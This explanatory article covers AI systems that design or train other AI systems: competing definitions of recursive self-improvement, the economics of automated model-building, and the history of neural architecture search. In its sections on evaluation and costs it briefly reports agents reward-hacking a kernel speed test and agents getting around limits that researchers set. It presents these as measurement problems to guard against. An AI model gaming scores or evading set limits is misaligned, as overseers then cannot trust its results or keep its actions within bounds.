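# AI systems that build other AI systems, and whether the process can keep improving itself

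## What does it mean for one AI system to create another?

Some AI systems help make other AI systems by choosing a design, writing the training code, preparing the data or testing the result. The system that does this work is the builder, and the system it helps make is the product. Software at Google was designing neural networks by 2016, and AI companies now give much broader jobs to agents, which are language models that act in steps, writing and running code, reading the results and deciding what to do next. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, agents at these companies repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute calls this handover of work AI R&D automation.

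A more dramatic possibility is that each system builds a better successor, a process usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Informed people disagree about whether it has begun, partly because they mean different things by the term.

### How a model is made

Most current AI is based on machine learning, which the Belfer Center defines as models learning patterns from data instead of following fixed, programmed rules. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. leerob's *Understanding AI* compares this process to a program loop. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is usually trained to predict what comes next in a stretch of text.

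Before a model can be trained, somebody has to collect and clean the data, since a model trained on poor text makes poor predictions. A language model can write new training examples, and software can pick which documents to keep. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, cite systems that do each of these things. Somebody also has to choose the architecture, meaning which layers the network has and how they connect, and software can search for a good one. The training code then feeds in the data, computes the errors and spreads the work over many chips. Writing and speeding up such code is ordinary programming, so a coding agent can do it.

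Pretraining is the first and largest training run, on general data. Post-training turns the resulting model into something useful. One common step is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on many examples of tasks with correct responses. An AI system can write the examples or grade the answers, and it can sometimes invent the training method. Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?* describes a project by the Japanese company Sakana AI in which a language model wrote a new algorithm for training models on preferences between answers. The last step is evaluation, in which developers test the finished model, and language models can grade those tests too.

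A machine can therefore take over some of the labour at every stage, but every stage also requires judgments that are harder to hand over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude is strong at carrying out well-specified experiments but much weaker at choosing goals. An agent could write every line of a training program while a person still decided what to train and whether the training had worked.

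### Five things that are easy to confuse

The simplest way for an AI system to make another is to copy itself. A trained model is a file of weights plus the program that runs it, so making a second one takes a file transfer and some available chips. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* scores the ability of a system to replicate itself across computers separately from the ability to do AI research. This separation makes sense because a copy has the same weights as the original and fails where the original fails, so making more copies doesn't produce a better model.

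Copying does multiply workers, though, which can matter a great deal. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a hundred tries. If a hundred copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, though this is useful only if there is some way to recognise the right answer. Copying doesn't help if the chance per try is zero. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading lab will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, most of it software. Such a workforce could run many more experiments, but any improvement would still have to come from those experiments.

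When an AI system designs a different system, the product need not resemble its builder. NASNet, a network that Google's design software produced in 2017, recognises objects in images but cannot design a network or do anything else its builder did.

A successor is a product that takes over its builder's job. If a Claude model designed and trained the next Claude, and that model then built the one after it, each would be the successor of the last. A case from October 2026 falls just short of this. The company Recursive released a model, Flint, and says that its automated research system, the Eureka Machine, contributed to Flint's architecture and training recipes. Turing Post reports that the company's next goal is to feed Flint back into the Eureka Machine. Until that happens, Flint is a product but not a successor, and building it has not improved the Eureka Machine.

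An agent can also rewrite its own harness, the code around the model that manages memory, tools, search and checking. This takes much less compute than training because the model's weights don't change. Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco built a system of this kind called AIDE², in which one agent proposes changes to the code of another agent with the same general design. The language models inside both agents stay fixed. A better harness can make an agent perform much better with the same model.

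Finally, any of these steps can repeat in a loop, and here some notation helps. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ is the feedback (test scores, error messages, a person's comments), I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes, and k counts the rounds. If I is the same in every round, the loop is ordinary optimization, however long it runs. It becomes recursive in the strict sense when the improver is itself among the things that change, so that round ten has a better improver than round one.

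### Two older arguments

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann sketched a theory of machines that construct copies of themselves. According to Turing Post, he argued that a machine above a certain threshold of complexity could in principle build something at least as complex as itself, while a machine below it could build only simpler things. This removes one objection to the idea of machines building machines, but it gives no reason to expect the new machines to be better than the ones that built them, which von Neumann was not trying to show.

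In a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it stayed under their control.

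The first step of Good's argument is hard to fault given his definition, because a machine that designs better than all its designers can presumably improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. The later steps need two more premises. The second machine must be better at designing machines in particular, and the next improvement must not be so much harder to find that the difficulty cancels out the added skill. The second premise is far from certain, since Srikanth and colleagues begin from the observation that ordinary research and development gives diminishing returns on rising spending. Good's argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, so it doesn't address whether a weaker system could reach that level by its own efforts.

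### "Self-replicating" software in 2017

The press conflated reproduction with improvement when it began covering architecture search. In January 2017 MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) described an experiment at Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, in which software designed a machine-learning system for a standard language-processing test. The design beat the published results of systems designed by humans. Other software, running on 800 graphics processors, had produced image-recognition designs that rivalled the best human ones. That headline was accurate, but ITPro, citing the same report, retold the story as *AI software learns to self-replicate*. By October, The Next Web's *Google’s AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers* (2017) was calling the technology, which Google had named AutoML, a "self-replicating master".

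The builder was a search program and its product was a network for one narrow task, so the builder had not copied itself. The network could not do the search program's work, so the process stopped after one generation. The search program also did not get better at searching during the experiment. People had chosen the tasks and supplied the processors. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, told MIT Technology Review that the method needed too much computing power to replace experts, even partially.

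Tom's Hardware's *Google's AutoML AI Won't Destroy The World (Yet)* was more restrained and proposed "self-assembling" or "self-optimizing" as better words. Those share the same fault in a milder form, since the program optimized another network. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI created a ‘child’ AI to help it solve problems* (2017) used a family metaphor for NASNet. That is closer, as long as readers remember that NASNet could not create other networks.

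### What different people mean by recursive self-improvement

Writers in 2026 define their terms more carefully, but they agree on them no more than before. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that this has not happened yet and may never happen. The AI Security Institute defines it as the full automation of AI R&D, with no need for human intervention. The two definitions are close, but Anthropic's describes one system and its replacement, while the institute's describes a whole research process that might involve many systems. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), published on the news site Axios, similarly describes a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

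Weco's definition requires much less. Srikanth and colleagues call a loop recursive self-improvement when each accepted rewrite of an agent's code becomes the agent that the next round edits. Only the harness has to change, and people may choose the tasks, the budget and the models. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has already happened, in an eight-day run that accepted seven of 99 proposals.

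In that run, the agent that did the rewriting (I in the notation above) was a production agent that Weco's staff had developed, and it stayed the same throughout. Only the agent being rewritten (X) changed. Each accepted agent became the next one to rewrite, but it never took over the rewriting. Stricter definitions of recursive self-improvement would exclude this. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term for a system that improves its own ability to make self-improvements, and Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, requires a lasting change that improves both future performance and the ability to produce further improvements. However, Weco's loop selected agents for their skill at AI research tasks, including engineering harnesses, so a higher score is some evidence of a better improver. That evidence is indirect, and the Weco team ran a separate experiment to check.

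Because these definitions differ, companies can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun and both be right. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of it in today's systems, while Anthropic says "not there yet". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also sets a goal of keeping people in the self-improvement loop, but a loop that needs those people would never count as complete under the AI Security Institute's definition. The definitions also change how to read forecasts. Turing Post relays one from an October 2026 report by Gladstone AI, in which most of the researchers consulted expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months, assuming the US government did not intervene. That is a startling prediction under Anthropic's definition, but under Weco's, recursive self-improvement had already happened when the forecast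 was made.

### Four tests

Asking narrower questions about each system is more informative. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has separate criteria for gains on tasks, abilities that a system retains, and better procedures for improvement. Adding a question about the long run gives four tests: whether the product is better, whether the gain lasts, whether the product is better at building AI systems, and whether the process avoids levelling off.

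Judging whether a product is better requires a fair score, and optimization readily produces unfair ones. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues had agents rewrite kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip, to run faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained. For the agent they started with, 55% of the cases counted as reward hacking.

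The standard defence is a held-out test, whose data the system under improvement never sees. In AIDE², each agent works from public scores, and the loop uses a private set of scores to decide whether to keep that agent. A held-out test can still mislead, because if a hundred equally good candidates take a noisy test, the top scorer will look like an improvement. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran their selected agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. They also gave every candidate in the loop the same budget for each task, so that an agent could not win by using more resources.

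A gain lasts if the next task starts from the improved system. Schmid points out that retrying a failed task is easy to mistake for learning, but an agent that fixes its program on the fifth attempt may begin the next task exactly as it began the last one. A lasting gain must be stored in the weights or the harness. It must also survive later changes. Liu and colleagues warn that successive modifications can interfere with each other and degrade the system's earlier abilities. An improvement found on a small model may also disappear on a large one.

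An AI system can be better at its job without being better at building AI systems. NASNet, for example, was an excellent image recogniser but could not build other systems. A builder's improving ability is how much better it can make an AI system under a fixed budget. The direct way to measure this is to give the old and new builders the same starting system and budget, then compare what they produce. Weco did this in a separate experiment, which the team calls the ignition test. The result was inconclusive. Trials are expensive because each is a complete improvement run, and three per builder were too few to distinguish a real difference from luck.

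Levelling off is the hardest of the four to rule out. Suppose a process gains one point in its first round. If every round adds the same, ten rounds add ten points. If each gain is 10% larger than the one before, ten rounds add about 16, and the total grows ever faster. If each gain is 10% smaller, ten rounds add about 6.5, and the total never passes 10. All three processes improve in every round, and after three rounds their totals are 3, 3.31 and 2.71. Noisy scoring could easily hide differences that small, so a short run of successes is weak evidence of which kind of process is under way.

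Self-improving agents also frequently hit an evaluation ceiling, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). Once all the good candidates score near the top of a fixed test, the test can no longer identify the better ones, and selection stalls even if better agents could still be found. From the outside, this looks the same as a system that has no improvements left to make.

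## Why do companies pay for AI that builds AI?

An AI builder that can't improve itself is still worth paying for if it produces a useful model for less than a human team would cost, or if it produces one for a company that can't hire such a team. The largest AI companies also worry about what a rival could do with a good builder, which can justify spending far more than they would save on wages.

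### Too few experts

*Building artificial intelligence that can build artificial intelligence* (Bownds, 2017) reprints part of an article by the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote that by some estimates only 10,000 people in the world had the education, experience and talent to build the algorithms behind the new AI products. The figure is rough, since it depends on how much a person must know to count as an expert, and it is nine years old. Metz also described why the skill, which some people called a "dark art", was hard to pass on. Researchers ran dozens or even hundreds of experiments on a network, adjusting one part and then another until something worked, and often could not explain why they had made a particular adjustment.

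In 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, proposed getting around the shortage of experts by having machine-learning software do part of their job. He hoped this approach, called AutoML, would reduce the expertise developers needed so that more of them could use machine learning, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*. Quoc Le, one of the Google researchers on the project, said of choosing a network's architecture, "We do it by intuition." A search program could instead try many designs and score each one.

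Pichai also had a product to sell. Google was trailing Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and MIT Technology Review noted that AutoML fitted Google's plan to present its cloud as the best place to build machine-learning products. A business with no experts could buy both the design software and the computing from Google. That is a reason to be careful with Pichai's forecast, but Google's claims aren't the only evidence of a shortage, because pay is partly independent evidence of it.

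Fortune (2026) reported in February that salaries for many roles at OpenAI start above $200,000, with shares on top. The average cost per employee is much higher. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) draws on the company's accounts, which show £258 million for an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. These averages include lawyers and salespeople, so they are only a rough guide to what a researcher earns.

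A few researchers get far larger offers. The Decoder reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired away more than 20 OpenAI employees. The best-known figure, a $100 million signing bonus, is in dispute, and *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) sets out the conflicting accounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and quite cheap compared with the value the companies create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. All three work for companies that compete for the same people, so none of them is neutral.

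Top pay may reflect competition for a few researchers rather than a general shortage. 宁 argues that companies bid for a star researcher according to what they would lose if a competitor hired that person, and calls the result a bottleneck premium. The premium goes to whichever job is currently holding up progress, so it moves when the bottleneck does. If that is right, a $100 million offer in California is very weak evidence about whether a hospital or a factory can find someone to train an image classifier. Software that makes routine model building easy would help the hospital. Meta has a different problem, since it wants more of the judgment that perhaps a few hundred people have.

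### What machine labour costs

In 2017, machine labour cost more than human labour for most purposes. Le and Barret Zoph, another Google researcher, ran experiments that occupied 800 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) for several weeks. Assuming three weeks, that is about 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, rented for $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the experiments would cost about $1.2 million. Le and Zoph laughed when MIT Technology Review asked whether they were putting themselves out of a job. Google then enlarged the team, partly to find cheaper ways of searching.

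The price of machine labour depends on what an hour of computing costs and how many hours a job takes. Rental prices for computing rose for much of autumn 2026, so savings have to come from getting more done per hour, through faster chips and better methods. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes one such method, a program called ShinkaEvolve that evolves computer code and reportedly solved complex optimization problems after trying only 150 samples. The announcement also advertises jobs, so Sakana probably chose its best cases.

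Agents can also do some of the coding and data preparation that Google's early software left to people. A company pays only for more computing when an agent builds another model, whereas an expert spends about as much salaried time on the tenth model of the year as on the first.

A worked example shows how large the saving could be. Suppose an expert costs a company $300,000 a year and delivers six models in that time, so each model costs $50,000 in labour. Suppose also that an agent can build an equally good model using 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 worth of calls to a language model. At the H100 price above, the agent's model costs

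1,000 × $2.95 + $300 = $3,250

or about a fifteenth as much. Only the rental price in this sum is real. The rest are assumptions, and the one about 1,000 hours matters most, because a small classifier might need ten hours and a large model might need millions.

The agent would still cost less than the expert after fairly big changes in chip prices. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53. Each model would cost $3,040 at the transaction price and $3,830 at the advertised price. On the B300, a newer Nvidia chip at $10.85 an hour, the same 1,000 hours would bring the total to $11,150, although a faster chip should finish sooner. With H100s, the agent could use about 16,800 hours before it cost as much as the expert. The comparison slightly understates the agent's advantage, because the expert also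 needs GPUs and the $50,000 doesn't include them.

A company should build a model only if the model is worth more than it costs. Detecting faulty parts automatically might save a factory $20,000 over several years. The factory would lose $30,000 if the expert built the detector for $50,000, but gain $16,750 if the agent built it for $3,250. Any other model worth between $3,250 and $50,000 is also worth building with the agent but not with the expert.

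The number of such tasks depends on how their values are distributed. If ten times as many tasks are worth at least $5,000 as are worth at least $50,000, and the same ratio holds for every tenfold drop in value, then cutting the cost of building a model to a fifteenth makes about 15 times as many tasks worth building one for. This doesn't depend on I. J. Good's argument about ever better machines, because a builder that never improved could still bring machine learning to many more users. Whether AutoML products have done so is an empirical question.

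These figures are for an ordinary company with many small tasks. A leading laboratory has hundreds of people working on a few enormous models, and wages matter less there than computing. Headhunters told 宁 that training a leading model can easily cost over $100 million, and that one excellent person's changes to the training method might save tens of millions of dollars in computing. Headhunters profit from high salaries, so they have an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is plausible. An agent that cut the computing for a $100 million run by 10% would save $10 million, the yearly cost of 33 of the experts in the example.

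### Competition between companies and countries

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies "racing to automate AI research" (Booth, 2026, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*). The bidding for researchers helps explain why. A company that will pay a fortune to keep one researcher from a rival should pay much more to avoid being the only one without an automated researcher. Even a modest chance of falling far behind is enough reason to spend, whether or not the company is confident that the technology will work. Each company's spending also gives the others more reason to spend.

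That also explains why, in Booth's account, the people building AI keep going even though they fear progress will soon accelerate violently. A company that stopped on its own would give up its position without stopping the others. This is a real reason to continue, but it is also convenient for a company that already wants to, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is acting on it or using it as an excuse.

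Hiring is an unreliable way to stay ahead, because researchers leave. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to People in AI data cited by 宁. A company that builds some of its researchers' know-how into software keeps that know-how when they leave. The incentive to build such software should therefore be strongest where turnover is high, even if the software is no cheaper than the researchers.

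But OpenAI does not seem to be planning for a smaller wage bill. The Decoder reports that the company expects pay costs to rise by $3 billion a year through 2030, even though Altman has set March 2028 as the target for a true automated AI researcher. The two plans are compatible if agents make good researchers more valuable. Someone who can tell which of a thousand possible experiments are worth running becomes more useful when the company can run a hundred of them.

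Governments have a related motive, which is to develop AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Sakana AI appeals to this motive by presenting its RSI (recursive self-improvement) Lab in Tokyo as part of Japan's effort to build such "sovereign" AI. Sakana argues that work on recursive self-improvement is happening almost entirely inside the world's two largest computing clusters. Japan has strong scientists and engineers but much less computing, so it needs methods that improve models with fewer experiments. If those methods work, countries that could never afford a giant cluster could build the systems they need.

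The weak point is that an efficient method also works for companies with many chips. Sakana promises to publish its research, including negative results, and the largest American and Chinese companies could then run the same method many more times. Efficient self-improvement would make it cheaper to take part, but it would close the gap with those companies only if extra computing soon stopped helping.

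### Investors' money

Investors put large sums into Recursive, the company that made Flint, before it had a product to sell. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement by Google's venture-capital arm, confirms that GV co-led an early funding round of $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The company was then four months old, with fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

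In January, before the company had a public name, its chief executive, Richard Socher, told Axios that "AI is code, and AI can code" (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). The pitch is that a program that can write programs can presumably improve AI systems, since they are programs too. But AI systems also contain weights, which a programmer can't read and correct like code. An agent can rewrite the training code, but someone still has to pay for the training run that shows whether the change helped.

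GV says Recursive's first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", aimed initially at AI research. That is five times the number of experts in the 2017 estimate. Employing 50,000 people at $300,000 each would cost $15 billion a year, so even a small chance of success can be worth investing in. If Recursive would be worth $465 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, a valuation of $4.65 billion would imply a 1% chance of success, ignoring the delay before any payoff and dilution from later share sales. The valuation is therefore much better evidence that investors expect success to be valuable than that they think it is likely.

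Several of Recursive's backers would benefit from its spending as well as its success. The Decoder lists Nvidia and AMD's venture arm among the investors, and both companies sell AI chips. In July, Recursive agreed to buy $410 million of cloud computing from Amazon over several years, equal to 63% of the funding round. An Amazon executive says in the press release (Amazon, 2026) that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", because every research loop generates the next experiment. Such demand would increase Amazon's revenue, but customers' bills could keep growing.

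The most confident public statements come from a company raising money, its investors and its suppliers, and outsiders can't easily check them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that policymakers depend too heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose about automating their research, according to Axios. The investment shows that people with a lot to lose take the idea seriously, but they would have made the same bet even if the technology were very uncertain.

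### What holds the spending back

Computing was scarce in 2026. A four-year-old chip would normally get cheaper, but 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the rental price of an H100 had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, apparently because companies couldn't get enough newer chips. The cloud provider Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21%, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Prices were volatile, and EconoTimes reported that by late November the H100 had fallen to $2.95, while its successor, the H200, had risen 14.7% in a single week.

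A company that owns its chips faces a similar problem, because an agent's experiments use machines that could be serving paying customers or training the next model. The company can't count on being able to buy enough extra chips to avoid this. 宁 notes that the four biggest cloud companies plan to spend over $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and that Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed all the cash from its operations. 宁 concludes that researchers' pay will last only as long as the buyers' cash and credit. Budgets for automated research presumably depend on the same cash.

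The $3,250 in the worked example is optimistic because it doesn't include the cost of failed experiments or of checking the result. Sakana AI reports that in its own work on self-improving systems, some changes passed benchmarks and then failed in real use, and some agents found ways around the limits it had set. This admission is more credible than the rest of Sakana's announcement because it doesn't help the company sell its work. The reward hacking in Weco's kernel tests was the same kind of problem.

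A better estimate of the cost of one usable model is

C = (G × r + m + h) / p

where G is the number of GPU-hours per attempt, r is the rental price, m is the cost of using the language model, h is the cost of having a person check the attempt, and p is the share of attempts that turn out to be usable. Suppose the expert from the earlier example spends two days on each check. With 250 working days in the year, that costs $2,400, and every attempt now costs $5,650.

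| Who builds the model | Cost of one usable model |
| --- | --- |
| Expert, six a year (salary only) | $50,000 |
| Agent, every attempt works, no checking | $3,250 |
| Agent, two days of checking, one attempt in four works | $22,600 |
| Agent, two days of checking, one attempt in ten works | $56,500 |

The agent breaks even when about one in nine of its attempts succeeds. Above that rate it saves money, but much less than the first calculation suggested, and fewer of the cheap tasks become worth doing. For example, the factory's $20,000 detector is no longer worth building if one attempt in four succeeds.

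Checks can also miss faults. If a model built by the agent has an extra 5% chance of failing in use, and a failure costs $200,000, the expected loss rises by $10,000 per model, about three times what the model cost to build in the optimistic case. A company that sorts holiday photographs can ignore this risk, but a bank that decides on loans has to account for it and may sensibly keep paying the expert.

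The number of usable models also depends on how many experts are available to check them. If one model in four succeeds, each usable model takes eight days of checking, so an expert who did nothing else could approve about 31 models a year, roughly five times the six they could build. To get past that limit, a company would have to automate the checking as well, and it would then need another way to detect the checker's mistakes.

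## How did programs first come to design neural networks?

Programs tuned neural networks long before they designed them. Training adjusts a network's weights but not its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each step). Researchers used to choose these settings by trial and error. In hyperparameter search, a program does this instead, training the same network under different settings and keeping the ones that score best on validation data, which are examples held out from training.

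Every such search has three parts, which *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) calls the search space (the options the program may try), the search strategy (how it decides what to try next) and the performance estimate (how it scores each option). A program can try every combination of three learning rates and four batch sizes, because there are only 12, but ten settings with five values each give almost 10 million combinations. When there are too many to try, the simplest strategy is random search, which tries combinations at random and keeps the best. This works better than it sounds, because a hundred random tries will on average find a combination in about the top 1% of the space, however big the space is.

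A network's architecture is a setting too, but an awkward one. A learning rate is a single number, whereas an architecture is a graph of operations and the connections between them. Some choices also exist only if others have gone a certain way, since a ten-layer network has no eleventh layer whose width needs choosing. Neural architecture search is the branch of AutoML that handles this. White and colleagues write the problem as

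min over a in A of L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) = argmin over w of L_train(w, a)

Here A is the search space and a is one architecture. Training finds w\*(a), the weights that give this architecture the smallest error on the training data (L_train). The program then looks for the architecture whose trained weights give the smallest error on the validation data (L_val). This takes a lot of computation because, in principle, the program must train every architecture before scoring it.

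By the late 1980s, researchers were trying to make programs that could design neural networks. One of the first such systems, from 1989, used an evolutionary algorithm. The field stayed small until Google's experiments in 2016.

### A network that writes networks

Zoph and Le (2016) observed in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* that a string of symbols can describe a network. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. They used convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters across the image to detect patterns. For each layer, the string gave the filters' height (1, 3, 5 or 7), width (the same four options) and number (24, 36, 48 or 64), along with the earlier layers that fed into it. One layer could take 64 forms, and a 15-layer network could take 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, before counting the different ways to connect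 the layers.

A second network, the controller, wrote the strings one symbol at a time. At each step it assigned a probability to each option, drew one according to those probabilities and used that choice as input for the next step. The software then built the network that the string described, trained it from scratch for 50 passes through 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The controller's reward was that accuracy cubed. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks, so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95, which differ by 0.05, give rewards that differ by 0.13.

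The controller then had to learn from the reward. Ordinary training would follow the slope of the error with respect to the weights, but no such slope connects the controller's weights to the accuracy of a different network. Zoph and Le used a policy gradient method, REINFORCE, which needs only the reward:

θ ← θ + η × (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ (Rₖ − b) ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ)

The controller has weights θ and learning rate η. It writes m strings in a batch, and Rₖ is the reward for string k. P is the probability that the controller gave to symbol aₜ, given the symbols before it, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to move θ to make that symbol more likely. The baseline b is a running average of earlier rewards. The update makes all the choices in a string more likely if its reward is above b, and less likely if it is below.

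Suppose the controller has only one choice to make, between filters of width 3 and width 5. It keeps a score for each, both zero at first, so each has a 50% chance. It draws width 3, and the resulting network earns a reward of 0.80 when the average is 0.70. For a choice like this, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the score of the option drawn and −0.5 for the other. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than the real one, the new scores are

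width 3: 0 + 1 × (0.80 − 0.70) × 0.5 = 0.05

width 5: 0 + 1 × (0.80 − 0.70) × (−0.5) = −0.05

and the probability of width 3 rises to 52.5%. If the controller next draws width 5 and earns only 0.60, the same rule raises the probability of width 3 again, to about 55%.

In the real search, one reward covered dozens of choices, so a poor choice in a good network also got credit. Such errors average out only over many networks, which is a large part of why the method was expensive. The controller tried 12,800 architectures on CIFAR-10, training 800 at a time, each on its own GPU. White and colleagues estimate that the whole effort took two weeks rather than the three assumed earlier, which lowers the estimated cost from $1.2 million to about $800,000.

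The simplest version of the search found a 15-layer network with an error rate of 5.50%. When the controller could also choose how far the filters move at each step, the search space was larger and the result slightly worse, at 6.01%. A third version, with two pooling layers (which shrink the image) at fixed positions, reached 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer themselves, and the error fell to 3.65%. The best human design of a similar kind had an error rate of 3.74%, but a leaner variant of it had 3.46%. It is fair to say that the network rivaled the best human design, though people made the last improvement to it.

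The language result was clearer. On Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection, the search designed a new recurrent cell, the unit that a network applies repeatedly as it moves through a text. The new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best previous model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Zoph and Le also ran random search on this task, and the controller found better cells than random search did.

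### A thousandfold cut in cost

The search that produced NASNet in 2017 saved computation by designing only a small block of layers, called a cell, and stacking copies of it. It still took about 2,000 GPU-days, which was too much for most universities and an obstacle for anyone hoping to sell architecture search as a cloud service.

Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, noticed that the search spent its computing on training each candidate to completion, then kept only one accuracy figure and discarded the weights. Their method, ENAS, keeps one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork, so candidates that use the same filter in the same place share its weights. ENAS alternates between training the shared weights on architectures the controller draws and training the controller by policy gradient with those weights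 frozen. It then retrains the best architecture from scratch.

The search took under 16 hours on a single GPU, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. Its CIFAR-10 network had an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for NASNet. However, *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the procedure is not guaranteed to settle on an answer, and that shared weights prevent any single architecture from reaching its best performance. The shared weights are a compromise among thousands of networks, so the network that performs best with them may not be the best when each network has its own weights.

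Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got rid of the controller altogether. Normally each connection in a cell carries one operation, such as a convolution or pooling. During a DARTS search, each connection carries all the candidate operations at once and mixes their outputs:

ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] × o(x)

The input is x, o(x) is the output of one operation, and αₒ is an adjustable score for that operation. With three candidates and equal scores, each contributes a third of the mixture. If the first one's score rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, its share becomes 79%. Because the shares change smoothly with the scores, the program can improve the architecture by gradient descent, the same way it trains the weights. It alternates between updating the scores α on validation data and updating the weights on training data. When the search ends, it keeps the operations with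 the highest scores and discards the rest.

The search had to keep the two kinds of data separate to work well. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the scores and the weights on the same pooled data, the resulting networks had errors of 3.56% and 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% from random search. With the data kept separate, the error fell to 2.76% after four GPU-days of searching.

### Random search comes close

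The 3.29% figure was itself a weak comparison. It came from drawing 24 random architectures and keeping the best, and the ENAS experiments had used only one. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a budget similar to that of DARTS. One version used early stopping: it trained many random architectures briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those for longer and repeated. This let it look at more than 700 image networks. Another version trained ENAS-style shared weights on random architectures, with no controller and no scores to learn, and then used those weights to pick a winner. These are the results on CIFAR-10, as Li and Talwalkar report them, with the cost of choosing among finalists included except for ENAS:

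| Search | Average error | GPU-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASNet (policy gradient) | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| ENAS | 2.89% (best network) | 0.5 (one run) |
| DARTS, rerun | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random, early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random, shared weights | 2.85% | 9.7 |

On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than DARTS, which scored 55.7 in the published result and 55.9 in the rerun. A language model with a human-designed architecture did better than both, at 54.4.

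Random search had some help, since Li and Talwalkar tuned its settings by hand and its image network had 4.3 million weights, against 3.3 million for the DARTS network. Its results were also inconsistent, with a second language run scoring 56.5 and six image runs averaging 2.92%. But the published methods had barely been checked this way, because none of the 12 architecture-search papers that Li and Talwalkar examined came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

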